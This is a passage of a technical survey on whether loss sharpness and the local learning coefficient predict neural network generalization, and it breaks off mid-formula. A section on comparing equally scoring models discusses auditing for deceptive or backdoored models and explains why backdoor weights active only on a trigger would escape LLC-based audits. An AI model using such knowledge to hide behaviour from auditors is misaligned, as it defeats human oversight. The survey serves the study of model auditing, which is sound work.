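This theorem is weaker than the slogan "flat minima generalize". It bounds the test loss of the noisy network, while users deploy the one without noise. The bound depends on the weight norm ‖w‖ as well as sharpness, so low sharpness alone does not guarantee low test loss. It is also only an upper bound, so the network with the higher bound may have the lower test loss.

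### Batch size

Much of the modern interest in sharpness comes from experiments that Keskar and colleagues published in 2017. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of training examples, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches tended to end in sharper minima and give worse test results than training with small batches.

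Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a three-layer MNIST network and a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. They fixed the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Dataset | Batch size | Hessian trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
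| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 299.0 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 825.7 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 1,658.8 | 76.6% |

The MNIST results fit the pattern, but on CIFAR-10 the flattest network was three points less accurate than the next flattest. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training.

The stage of training may also explain part of the MNIST result. In the same number of passes through the data, a network trained with batches of 32 takes 16 times as many steps as one trained with batches of 512. Classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the correct class. The curvature of this loss with respect to the correct class's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. The loss therefore becomes flatter as p approaches 1 on the training data. In one MNIST run with batches of 32, the trace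 fell from 30.8 after five passes to 0.4 after 20, while accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 98.5%.

### One function, many values of sharpness

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017, when they showed that a ReLU network's sharpness can be changed as much as one likes without changing its function. In the two-weight network, moving along the valley from u = v = 1 to u = 10, v = 0.1 raised the largest eigenvalue from 4 to 200.02. (Many authors halve the squared error, which makes these values 2 and 100.01.) The largest eigenvalue on the valley floor is 2(u² + v²), so it reaches about 2 million at u = 1,000, v = 0.001. Sharpness measured with larger changes to the weights also varies along the valley. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights raises the loss by 0.02 on average at u = v = 1 and by 1.00 at u = 10, v = 0.1. The network generalizes equally well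 at all these settings because its function is the same.

The objection proves that raw sharpness does not determine generalization, but sharpness may still rank the networks that training produces by how well they generalize, because training may rarely reach such lopsided weights. Cheng and colleagues suggest that *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, encourages balance between layers. In the two-weight network, the point on the valley floor with the smallest penalty is also the flattest. An auditor can't rely on this balance, since a supplier could rescale the layers after training and raise the sharpness without changing any prediction.

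Scaling the Hessian by the size of each weight is one form of *adaptive sharpness*. Another form changes each weight by a random fraction of its own size. In the two-weight network, u becomes u(1 + σε₁) and v becomes v(1 + σε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are standard normal random numbers. Since uv = 1 on the valley floor, the output for an input of 1 becomes (1 + σε₁)(1 + σε₂). This output doesn't depend on u or v, so the average rise in loss is 2σ² + σ⁴ everywhere on the floor.

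This removes the problem of rescaling, but other changes to the weights also leave the function unchanged. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which depends only on the differences between scores. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that adding the same numbers to every class's final-layer weights doesn't change any of the probabilities but can make a raw quantity based on flatness grow without limit.

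Adaptive sharpness has this weakness too. Suppose the final layer receives a single feature with value 1 and has weights of 1 and −1 for two classes, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Adding 10 to both weights makes them 11 and 9 but doesn't change the probabilities. The adaptive version of the trace still rises from 0.21 to 21.2, because it multiplies each weight's curvature by the square of that weight.

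Normalization layers also make raw sharpness ambiguous. Many networks that use them compute the same function when all their weights double, but their raw Hessian eigenvalues fall to a quarter. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, two different training schedules can produce the same function at every step while one network's weights grow exponentially relative to the other's. If the ratio between their weights grows by 0.01% per step, it will reach about 22,000 after 100,000 steps, and the raw eigenvalues of the network with larger weights will be nearly 500 million times smaller than the other's. Adaptive sharpness cancels this effect.

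### The large comparisons

Sharpness did comparatively well in the first large test, which used more than 10,000 image classifiers assembled by Jiang and colleagues. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, note that measures based on flatness correlated better with generalization there than measures based on weight norms or on the course of training. Cheng and colleagues quote scores for two measures that combine sharpness with the weight norm. Kendall's τ was 0.398 with worst-case sharpness and 0.360 with average-case sharpness. Both scores are well above the 0.11 of the measure that detects only depth, but the two measures still put roughly 30% and 32% of pairs in the wrong order. Leaving out the weight norm made little difference.

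*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* showed that averages like these can hide complete failures in particular settings. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger datasets and more modern architectures and found little or no correlation with generalization, according to Zhang, Sun and Liu. Correcting for rescaling had answered Dinh's objection but had not produced a reliable predictor. Zhang, Sun and Liu also describe a 2023 theoretical result by Wen and others that flatness provably implies generalization in some settings, while in others even the flattest possible model fails to generalize.

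The values can also shift with the training method. Zhang and Louis examined a leading PAC-Bayes measure,

(1/√n) · √(‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10)

where n is the number of training examples and σ reflects how much noise the weights can tolerate. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, it gave nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different.

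They also trained networks on 10,000 images with increasing shares of wrong labels. With the Adam training algorithm, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of wrong labels grew. With SGD at the same learning rate, it stayed around 12 to 13. An auditor who set a threshold between these ranges would flag the SGD network trained on clean labels and pass the Adam network trained on the most corrupted ones.

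Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training data. The bound tracked the difficulty of the datasets and the number of wrong labels. But it uses the architecture and the training data rather than the trained weights, so it can't distinguish between two trained models with the same architecture and data.

### The 2026 re-test

A 2026 re-test by Cheng and colleagues offers a partial explanation for the mixed record. For each combination of dataset, architecture and training algorithm, they trained about 50 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. They kept the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 in each of the settings below.

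They compared ordinary adaptive curvature, which describes the effect of infinitesimal weight changes, with the rise in loss after random changes typically half the size of each weight. They also tested the *function norm*, the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of images after subtracting each image's average score. It depends only on the network's outputs, so changing the weights without changing the function leaves it the same. The table shows the share of pairs that each measure put in the wrong order, where chance is 50%.

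| Setting | Adaptive Hessian trace | Sharpness with large changes | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 without normalization | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 without normalization | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet without normalization | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% |
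| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer without normalization | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% |

On most of these networks, the curvature at the minimum predicted the generalization gap no better than chance. On the vision transformer with normalization, the correlation was strongly negative (τ of about −0.70), so flatter transformers usually had larger gaps. Measuring sharpness over larger changes to the weights made a large difference in most settings. One likely reason is that every network here was confident on its training data, so the remaining curvature was tiny and mostly reflected how confident the network was.

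Cheng and colleagues got their best results by using sharpness and complexity together. They compared two networks only if one was lower on both measures, and predicted that this network would have the smaller generalization gap. With large-change sharpness and the function norm, the prediction was wrong for fewer than 4% of the eligible pairs in five of the eight settings. It was wrong for 9.4% and 12.8% in the two transformer settings and for 31.3% with the WideResNet without normalization. When they pooled 223 networks from six settings, the error rate was 2.7%. The pooled result matters to auditors because the models they compare are likely to come from different sources.

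Part of this improvement comes from skipping the hard pairs, where the two measures disagree. For the VGG13 with normalization, the measures alone misorder 21.2% and 24.1% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 65% of pairs and be wrong on about 8% of those. The actual error rate on agreed pairs was 2.8%, so skipping pairs doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the additional gain is smaller than the full drop from 21.2% to 2.8%.

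Cheng and colleagues define the generalization gap as test loss minus training loss, rather than test error minus training error. If a network misclassifies an image and scores the correct class 5 below its first choice, the loss is about 5. Doubling all the network's scores raises the loss to about 10 but leaves its mistakes unchanged. It also doubles the function norm, so the norm may predict overconfidence as well as error. These results are correlations on small image classifiers, and the procedure only ranks models against each other.

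### New definitions of sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu argue that the unevenness of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters more than their size. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results p₁, p₂, and so on add up to 1, and calculate the *Rényi entropy*:

H_α = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

*Rényi sharpness* is −H_α, where the adjustable number α sets how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. A layer with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a layer with 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 both have a trace of 4. The first has a Rényi sharpness of −1.39 for every α. The second has −0.72 with α = 0.5 and −0.21 with α = 1.5, so it counts as sharper. Multiplying all the eigenvalues in a layer by 100 doesn't change its Rényi sharpness, so rescaling layers doesn't affect the measure. For the same reason, a layer with very high but equal curvature in every direction counts as flat.

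Zhang, Sun and Liu begin their case for the measure by observing that a small change in a layer's input has the same effect as a matching change in its weights. If the input h becomes h + ρAh, where A is a rotation, the layer with weights W computes W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h. Differences between training and test data thus behave somewhat like changes to the weights. They then prove two PAC-Bayes bounds that tighten as the eigenvalues become more even, but the bounds contain constants that they do not evaluate.

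The evidence that Rényi sharpness ranks real networks is again a correlation. The experiments used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and a simple vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with different learning rates, training algorithms and weight decay. Rényi sharpness had a stronger Kendall correlation with the gap in loss than the trace, weight norms and adaptive sharpness did. However, the plotted results use whichever α gave the highest correlation, and finding that α requires knowing the gaps. The paper also gives a rule for choosing α from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, which an auditor could apply to a single model. The rule agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

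Ahmed and colleagues try to define sharpness so that it doesn't depend on how the weights represent the function. They use the *Fisher information matrix* G, which describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights change. Their sharpness is the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss. It measures the curvature of the loss relative to the sensitivity of the predictions. They prove that it stays the same under any smooth change of weights that preserves the function.

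The proof requires the full Fisher matrix, which is too large to compute for most networks. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues estimate only its diagonal, and they acknowledge that this loses the exact invariance. The new measure also adds little information in their batch-size comparison. In all six rows of the table above, it is about 430 to 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace, and it ranks the networks in the same order.

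When they varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, lower sharpness no longer went with higher accuracy. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut their sharpness measure from about 386,000 to 95,000, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.9%. They explain that the network trained at the higher rate had not converged properly, and that the measure is reliable only after convergence. As printed, their PAC-Bayes bound also contradicts their conclusion that flatter minima generalize better, because sharpness is in the denominator and the bound therefore tightens as sharpness rises.

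### A bound for small transformers

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses sharpness and weight norm together to prove a bound for transformers that learn functions of T-bit strings. Any such function is a weighted sum of parity checks, each of which tests whether a certain group of bits contains an even number of ones. Its *degree* D is the size of the largest group, and its *sparsity* s is the number of groups.

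A transformer can be built by hand that computes the target function exactly, with a Hessian trace that grows no faster than s · D³. If a trained transformer fits its training data perfectly, and its sharpness and weight norm are no larger than those of the hand-built one, PAC-Bayes theory gives an upper bound on its test loss after noise is added to its weights. This holds even if the two transformers work in completely different ways. The bound is looser for functions of higher degree and sparsity.

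The theorem assumes that training finds such a solution, so Lintilhac and Shaikh tested this assumption on transformers with two layers and one attention head. Sharpness and norms were both about a hundred times smaller in the trained networks than in the hand-built ones. The trained networks' generalization gaps grew with degree and sparsity, as the bound predicts.

The numerical guarantee is much weaker. For ten groups of two bits in a 20-bit string, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples if measurements on the hand-built network replace one term of the formula. The fully proven version needs about 2 billion examples. There are only about a million different 20-bit strings, so the training set would contain each one nearly 2,000 times on average. The bound also depends on the degree and sparsity of a known target function, whereas an auditor is trying to discover what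 function a model computes.

### Why better training does not make a better measurement

The most practical success of this research is *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. SAM tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, which equals the ordinary loss plus worst-case sharpness. At each step, it moves a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights, which avoids computing the Hessian (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025, *Monge SAM*).

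SAM often improves test accuracy. In experiments by Zhang, Sun and Liu, it raised the accuracy of a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 from 81.5% to 83.6%, and that of a ResNet56 from 72.6% to 74.9%. These gains alone do not establish that measured sharpness predicts which finished model generalizes best.

But these experiments compare the same training recipe with and without SAM, while an auditor compares models from different recipes. Suppose recipe A gives a sharpness of 10 and a test error of 5%, and SAM lowers these to 5 and 4%. Recipe B gives 100 and 3%, and SAM lowers these to 50 and 2.5%. Both models from recipe A are flatter than both models from recipe B but have higher test error, so ranking the models by sharpness puts four of the six pairs in the wrong order.

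SAM's benefit may not come entirely from finding flatter minima, either. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis study SAM on the loss (1 − uv)², the same landscape as in the two-weight example. Its flattest minima are at u = v = 1 and u = v = −1. With a large ρ, SAM can instead settle at u = v = 0, a saddle where the loss is 1 and decreases in some directions. More generally, they show that SAM can be drawn to saddles and even to maxima. A better-defined sharpness also doesn't always give better training. When Zhang, Sun and Liu fine-tuned a large vision transformer on CIFAR-100, ordinary SAM reached 89.4% accuracy, while the version that corrects for rescaling reached 88.8%.

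Cheng and colleagues point out that weight decay has the same limitation. It penalizes the sum of squared weights and often improves test performance, but among their VGG13 networks without normalization, ranking by weight size put 46.7% of pairs in the wrong order.

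## The local learning coefficient in language models

Rescaling two layers of a network can change its sharpness without changing its function. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) avoids this problem by measuring how fast the region of nearly equal loss shrinks as we tolerate less extra loss. But nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, and the estimates researchers use instead can reduce to ordinary sharpness.

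### The volume law

Suppose we accept any weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. These weights fill a region of weight space, and its volume V(ε) shrinks as ε does. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ, for very small ε

where c is a constant. (This λ is unrelated to the eigenvalue that often has the same symbol.) In some cases the formula also contains a power of log(1/ε), which doesn't affect λ. Three small losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves.

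| Loss | Weights with a loss below ε | Size of the region | LLC | Size after ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | a disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 | 1/10,000 of the original |
| (u + v)² | a strip around the line v = −u | proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| u⁴ | an interval around zero | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/10 |

The loss (u + v)² has two weights but an LLC of only 1/2, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. In simple cases like these, a direction where the loss rises like a parabola adds 1/2 to the LLC, one where it rises like u⁴ adds 1/4, and a flat one adds nothing. If the loss rises like a parabola in every direction, a network with d weights has an LLC of d/2, the highest possible value. The Hessian can't distinguish a u⁴ direction from a flat one, since its eigenvalue is zero for both.

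The LLC, λ, also measures information. Halving the loss tolerance ε multiplies the volume of weights within tolerance by 2^(−λ), so specifying weights within the new tolerance takes about λ extra bits. This refines the old argument that flat minima have short descriptions.

In the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)², the acceptable weights form a narrow strip along the curve uv = 1. The strip is about 1.41√ε wide at u = v = 1 and about 0.2√ε wide at u = 10, v = 0.1, where the largest eigenvalue is fifty times higher. Both widths are proportional to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2 at both settings, and the difference in sharpness affects only the constant c. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth, reversible change of weights that preserves the loss leaves the LLC unchanged, because it can stretch or squeeze volumes only by a bounded factor, which can't alter the exponent.

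### What a low value means

The LLC comes from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights (the *prior*) and updates it on n examples to get another (the *posterior*). Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain how such a learner chooses between two minima, A and B, that fit the data equally well. To a first approximation,

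log odds of A over B = (λ_B − λ_A) · ln n

With a million examples, A is favored by about a million to one if its LLC is lower by 1. If one minimum fits better, its advantage grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs any difference in LLC. However, networks learn by gradient descent rather than in this way, and Wang and Murfet call the match between the two a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

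A low LLC also means "simple for this architecture", which may differ from simple in any ordinary sense. Lau and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-weight model that blends two functions:

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where the LLC is 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where the LLC is 1/16. The lookup table has the lower LLC because w⁸ stays close to zero over a wide range of w. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, since the weights of a real network define an algorithm instead of blending two existing ones.

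They wrote it partly in response to Skalse (2023), who argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A Bayesian learner's preference for a low LLC is already implicit in how the model's weights map to functions. Explaining generalization also requires showing that functions with a low LLC work on new data. Skalse's counterexample is a 15-weight model of polynomials in which the LLC ranks two functions in the opposite order to their intuitive plausibility.

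In the discussion that followed, one defender of the theory argued that it comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, but accepted that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks and that the theory would probably help explain sudden changes during training. The two sides largely agreed, which leaves the LLC in much the same position as sharpness, because researchers have to establish any link to generalization in a real network by experiment.

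### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, estimate the LLC from a random walk around the trained weights w*:

1. Start at w* and compute the gradient g of the loss on a small random batch of data.
2. Move the weights a little way downhill, pull them back slightly toward w*, and add random noise. With step size η, the change is −(η/2) · [nβ · g + γ · (w − w*)] plus noise of variance η in every weight. Here n is the number of examples, β is 1/ln n, and γ is the strength of the pull.
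3. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by n/ln n.

With a million examples, n/ln n is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of about 724.

Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives a value that does not depend on steepness. If the loss along one direction is ½μu², the walk settles into a distribution with variance 1/(nβμ). Samples stay closer to w* when μ is larger, which offsets the steeper rise in loss, so the average rise is 1/(2nβ) for any μ. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for u⁴ gives 1/4.

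The cancellation works only if the data outweigh the pull toward w*. With the pull included, each direction contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

In the two-weight network, μ is 4 at the balanced setting and about 200 at the lopsided one. With γ = 100 and nβ = 1,000, the estimates are 0.49 and 0.50, both nearly right. With nβ = 10, they are 0.14 and 0.48, so the estimate again depends on sharpness. Lau and colleagues rescaled a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimate each time, but they had to adjust the sampler by hand using the known rescaling factor. An auditor wouldn't know that factor, though Lau and colleagues suggest that standard adaptive methods could learn the adjustment.

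Researchers tested the estimator's accuracy on deep linear networks, which have many layers but only linear functions, because a recent theorem gives the correct LLC for these networks. The estimates closely matched the theory across more than 500 random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights. They also matched when the minimum was found by training, as it would be in practice.

Nobody knows the true value for any of the other large networks they tested. Their ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 had lower estimates and higher test accuracy when trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. Their language model was a two-layer transformer with 3.3 million weights. Ten training runs gave similar estimates, all a small fraction of the number of weights. This shows that the estimator is repeatable on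 a small language model, but it doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

The estimate depends heavily on the settings. Steps that are too small can give an underestimate, because the walk doesn't get far enough, and steps that are too large can give an overestimate or make the walk diverge. Too strong a pull toward the starting weights hides the shape of the loss. The estimate can be negative if the walk reaches weights with a lower loss than it started from, although the LLC itself is never negative. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates between models that share a context, such as models that differ in a single training choice.

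In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob raises the deeper objection that the exponent describes a limit real networks may never approach, and that small imperfections can change the exponent. For example, the loss u⁴ + 0.0001u² has an LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But for any ε well above 10⁻⁸, the region with loss below ε shrinks as it would for u⁴ alone, with an exponent of about 1/4. The walk explores rises in loss of roughly ln n/n, so it would need billions of examples to reveal the correct value. Vaintrob argues that in a network with millions of such directions, the estimate doesn't settle at a fixed number, although the theory predicts that it will. Vaintrob still values the experiments, and suggests describing the estimates as physical quantities like heat capacity, which can be informative at a given temperature without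 taking a limit.

### Comparing models with equal scores

In 2023, researchers at Timaeus, an organization that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, argued that auditors need a way to compare models that score equally well on evaluations, since one might be deceptive and another honest. Comparing the models' weights doesn't help, because very different weights can produce the same function and similar weights can produce different functions. Comparing losses doesn't help either, and comparing outputs would take an astronomical number of inputs, some of which might trigger the behavior the auditor fears. The researchers proposed using the local learning coefficient (LLC) the way mathematicians use an *invariant*, a number that can differ between two shapes only if the shapes are different. Two models with different LLCs are qualitatively different, but two models with equal LLCs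 may or may not be. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still presents the theory as a way to understand and predict how AI systems generalize.

The argument is right that equal scores don't imply equal models, but a difference in LLC doesn't imply a difference in behavior either. Take the network v · ReLU(u · x) again, with one training example whose input is 1 and correct output is 0. With either u = 1, v = 0 or u = −1, v = 0, the network returns zero for every input. Near u = 1 the unit is on, and the loss rises when v moves away from zero, so the LLC is 1/2. Near u = −1 the unit is off for the training example, and small changes to either weight leave the loss at zero, so the LLC is 0. An auditor could correctly conclude from these two values that the weights are arranged differently, but would be wrong to expect different outputs.

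Hidden behavior may also leave the LLC unchanged. Suppose a backdoor uses some weights that affect the output only when the trigger is present. Small changes to these weights don't affect the loss on ordinary text, so the weights add nothing to the LLC measured on that text. Real backdoors may share weights with normal behavior and so change the LLC somewhat, but the definition gives no reason to expect a large change, or to expect a rise rather than a fall. Methods that sample weights to detect triggered inputs avoid this problem by measuring the loss on the suspicious inputs themselves.

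Wang and Murfet describe a case where the comparison is informative. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that two rules fit perfectly. The Nested rule requires the brackets to be properly nested. The Equal-Count rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it would accept the string )(. Models that learn Nested have the same training loss as models that learn Equal-Count but behave differently on new strings, which is the situation the Timaeus researchers had in mind.

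Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the LLC of each solution. They then changed the training data to raise the LLC of the solution they didn't want, which shifted the share of retrained models that learned each rule. This is good evidence that the LLC affects what networks learn. But unlike a typical auditor, they already knew both rules and controlled the training data. The experiment also works only because each solution's LLC depends on the data, so an auditor who measured the same two models on a different mix of strings could get different values, and perhaps a different ranking. If two models of unknown origin had estimates of 900 and 1,100, the auditor would have a reason to examine them more closely but couldn't tell from the estimates which one was safer.

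### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether measurements of this kind pick out the parts of a language model that perform a known task. They studied Pythia-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, whose developers released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training). It has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one *MLP* (a block of ordinary neurons), for a total of 144 components.

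The task was to predict the next closing bracket in a nested string with four kinds of bracket. After ( [ ], for instance, the correct closing bracket is a round one. After training, the model's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

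Ji and colleagues identified the circuit for this task without using the geometry of the loss. They set the output of each component to zero, a test called *zero-ablation*, and combined the results with other interventions to assign roles to 26 components. The early components encode the brackets and track which are still open, and later ones look up the type of bracket needed and turn it into a prediction. As a check, they removed the part of the early components' signal that records the open brackets, and accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

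They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Their main measure was the *Fisher trace*, which indicates how much the model's predictions change on average when small random noise is added to a component's weights. It is closely related to average-case sharpness, but it compares the new predictions with the model's original predictions instead of the correct answers. They compared the Fisher trace with the component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions change under zero-ablation.

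Changes in the Fisher trace between adjacent checkpoints correlated with changes in the causal effect. The median partial rank correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, and Ji and colleagues found similar values on a second set of strings. The levels of the two quantities were much more weakly correlated, with a median partial correlation of 0.15.

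Much of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect across all components, instead of with its own, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. A component's own effect fit better than these substitutes in 82% of cases, so the Fisher trace carries some information specific to that component. But a rise in one attention head's trace mainly indicates that something is changing throughout the model. The correlation was also only slightly higher for the circuit's 26 components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49).

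The LLC itself should be closer to a count of constrained directions than to a sum of their steepness. Ji and colleagues calculated such a count from the curvatures, using a formula like the one above with a very large weight on the data. The count was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own changes and 0.13 with the shared trend. For the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with their own changes was only 0.09. These components became more important mainly because the loss grew steeper along directions that were already constrained. The LLC doesn't measure this steepness. The losses 0.01u² and 100u² both have an LLC of 1/2, although moving u the same distance from 0 raises the second 10,000 times as much as the first. This makes the LLC robust to rescaling, but it also means the LLC can miss how strongly a component affects the output.

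### How far the samples move

Ji and colleagues also examined the random walk that produces LLC estimates. They defined a region of weight space in which the model still makes nearly the same predictions. Among other conditions, its accuracy could change by at most two percentage points. They ran the walk with the standard software library's settings on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints. None of the 48 runs ended inside the region.

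The noise explains why. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, each step adds noise of variance 10⁻⁵ to every weight. After 160 steps, this moves a weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight. A longer walk would be worse, because the standard pull of γ = 100 lets a weight in a flat direction move by about 0.1.

The resulting estimates were mostly negative, with a median of −172 at one setting, because the downhill steps had in effect trained the model further on the bracket strings and pushed its loss below the starting value. With settings that gave the data much less weight, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 for the finished model to an average of 10.56 for the samples. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.83, so the samples had lost almost all of the finished model's ability to predict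 closing brackets.

A stronger pull can keep the walk close enough, but Ji and colleagues calculated that this would require a γ of about 700,000. When they set γ to a million, all 48 runs stayed inside the region, but at that strength the gradient of the loss has almost no influence on where the walk goes. The samples come from the prior, which here is random noise around the trained weights, and they would look the same whatever the model had learned. The average rise in loss over such samples is average-case sharpness multiplied by a constant, so it changes when someone rescales the layers, which is the problem the LLC was supposed to solve.

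A better sampler doesn't remove the difficulty. Ji and colleagues used one that draws correctly from the intended distribution, and their estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. They could also calculate the contribution of curvature at any weight on the data without a random walk. As Vaintrob would expect, this contribution never leveled off, and over much of the range it roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in the weight on the data. Terms beyond curvature, such as u⁴, are the main thing that singular learning theory adds to the older picture of flat minima. They typically made up less than 0.1% of the estimate when the noise was at most 2.5% of the size of a typical network weight. Their share grew to about 2.4% when the noise was 20%, but about half of the measurements then included samples outside the region.

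Estimates from walks that leave the region can still contain information. During training, they rose and fell with how clearly the model represented the distance to the last unmatched bracket (partial correlation 0.46), which none of the local measurements did. But the correlation between changes at adjacent checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates didn't show when the representation formed. Researchers have applied LLC estimates and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that a walk with standard settings may measure heavily damaged versions of a model rather than the model itself, though this doesn't make the Pythia work worthless.

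Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task, and their most encouraging result did not carry over to ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and the causal effects ranked the 144 components similarly on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Both figures depend on how the noise is scaled. When the researchers gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, instead of scaling it to the typical weight in its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. They could tell which scaling agreed better with the causal effects because they had measured those effects separately.

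## Loss curvature and memorized training data

Sharpness and the LLC each give one number for a whole network or for one of its parts. Networks memorize individual training examples, so researchers who use curvature to detect memorization usually measure the curvature of the loss on a single example. This works fairly well on image classifiers when the researcher already has the example, but the method is much less useful for finding memorized data the researcher has never seen.

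### The memorization score

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Vitaly Feldman, 2019) introduced the memorization score, which is how much more often networks give an example its assigned label when they have trained on it than when they haven't. Suppose we train 100 networks on a set of animal photographs, and another 100 on the same set minus one photograph of a white tiger. If 90 of the first group and 30 of the second label that photograph "tiger", its score is 0.6. For an ordinary orange tiger, the counts might be 99 and 98, for a score of 0.01, because networks can learn to recognize it from the other tigers. For a cat mislabeled as a truck, the counts for "truck" might be 100 and 0, for a score of 1.

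*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) computed the exact score for just 150 images from CIFAR-100, because doing so requires retraining without each example in turn. Feldman and Zhang's shortcut of training on random subsets tracked the exact score closely, but it requires training thousands of networks, which is too many for most purposes.

### Curvature around an input

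Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed a substitute that needs only one training run. They keep the weights fixed, change the pixels of a training image slightly, and measure how the slope of the loss changes. If a network has learned an image as a special case, a small change to the image should disturb its answer more than it would for other images.

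The quantity they want is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, taken with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. With eigenvalues of 3 and −1, for example, it is 9 + 1 = 10. Squaring keeps positive and negative curvature from canceling. To avoid computing the Hessian, they estimate

Curv(x) = average of ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²

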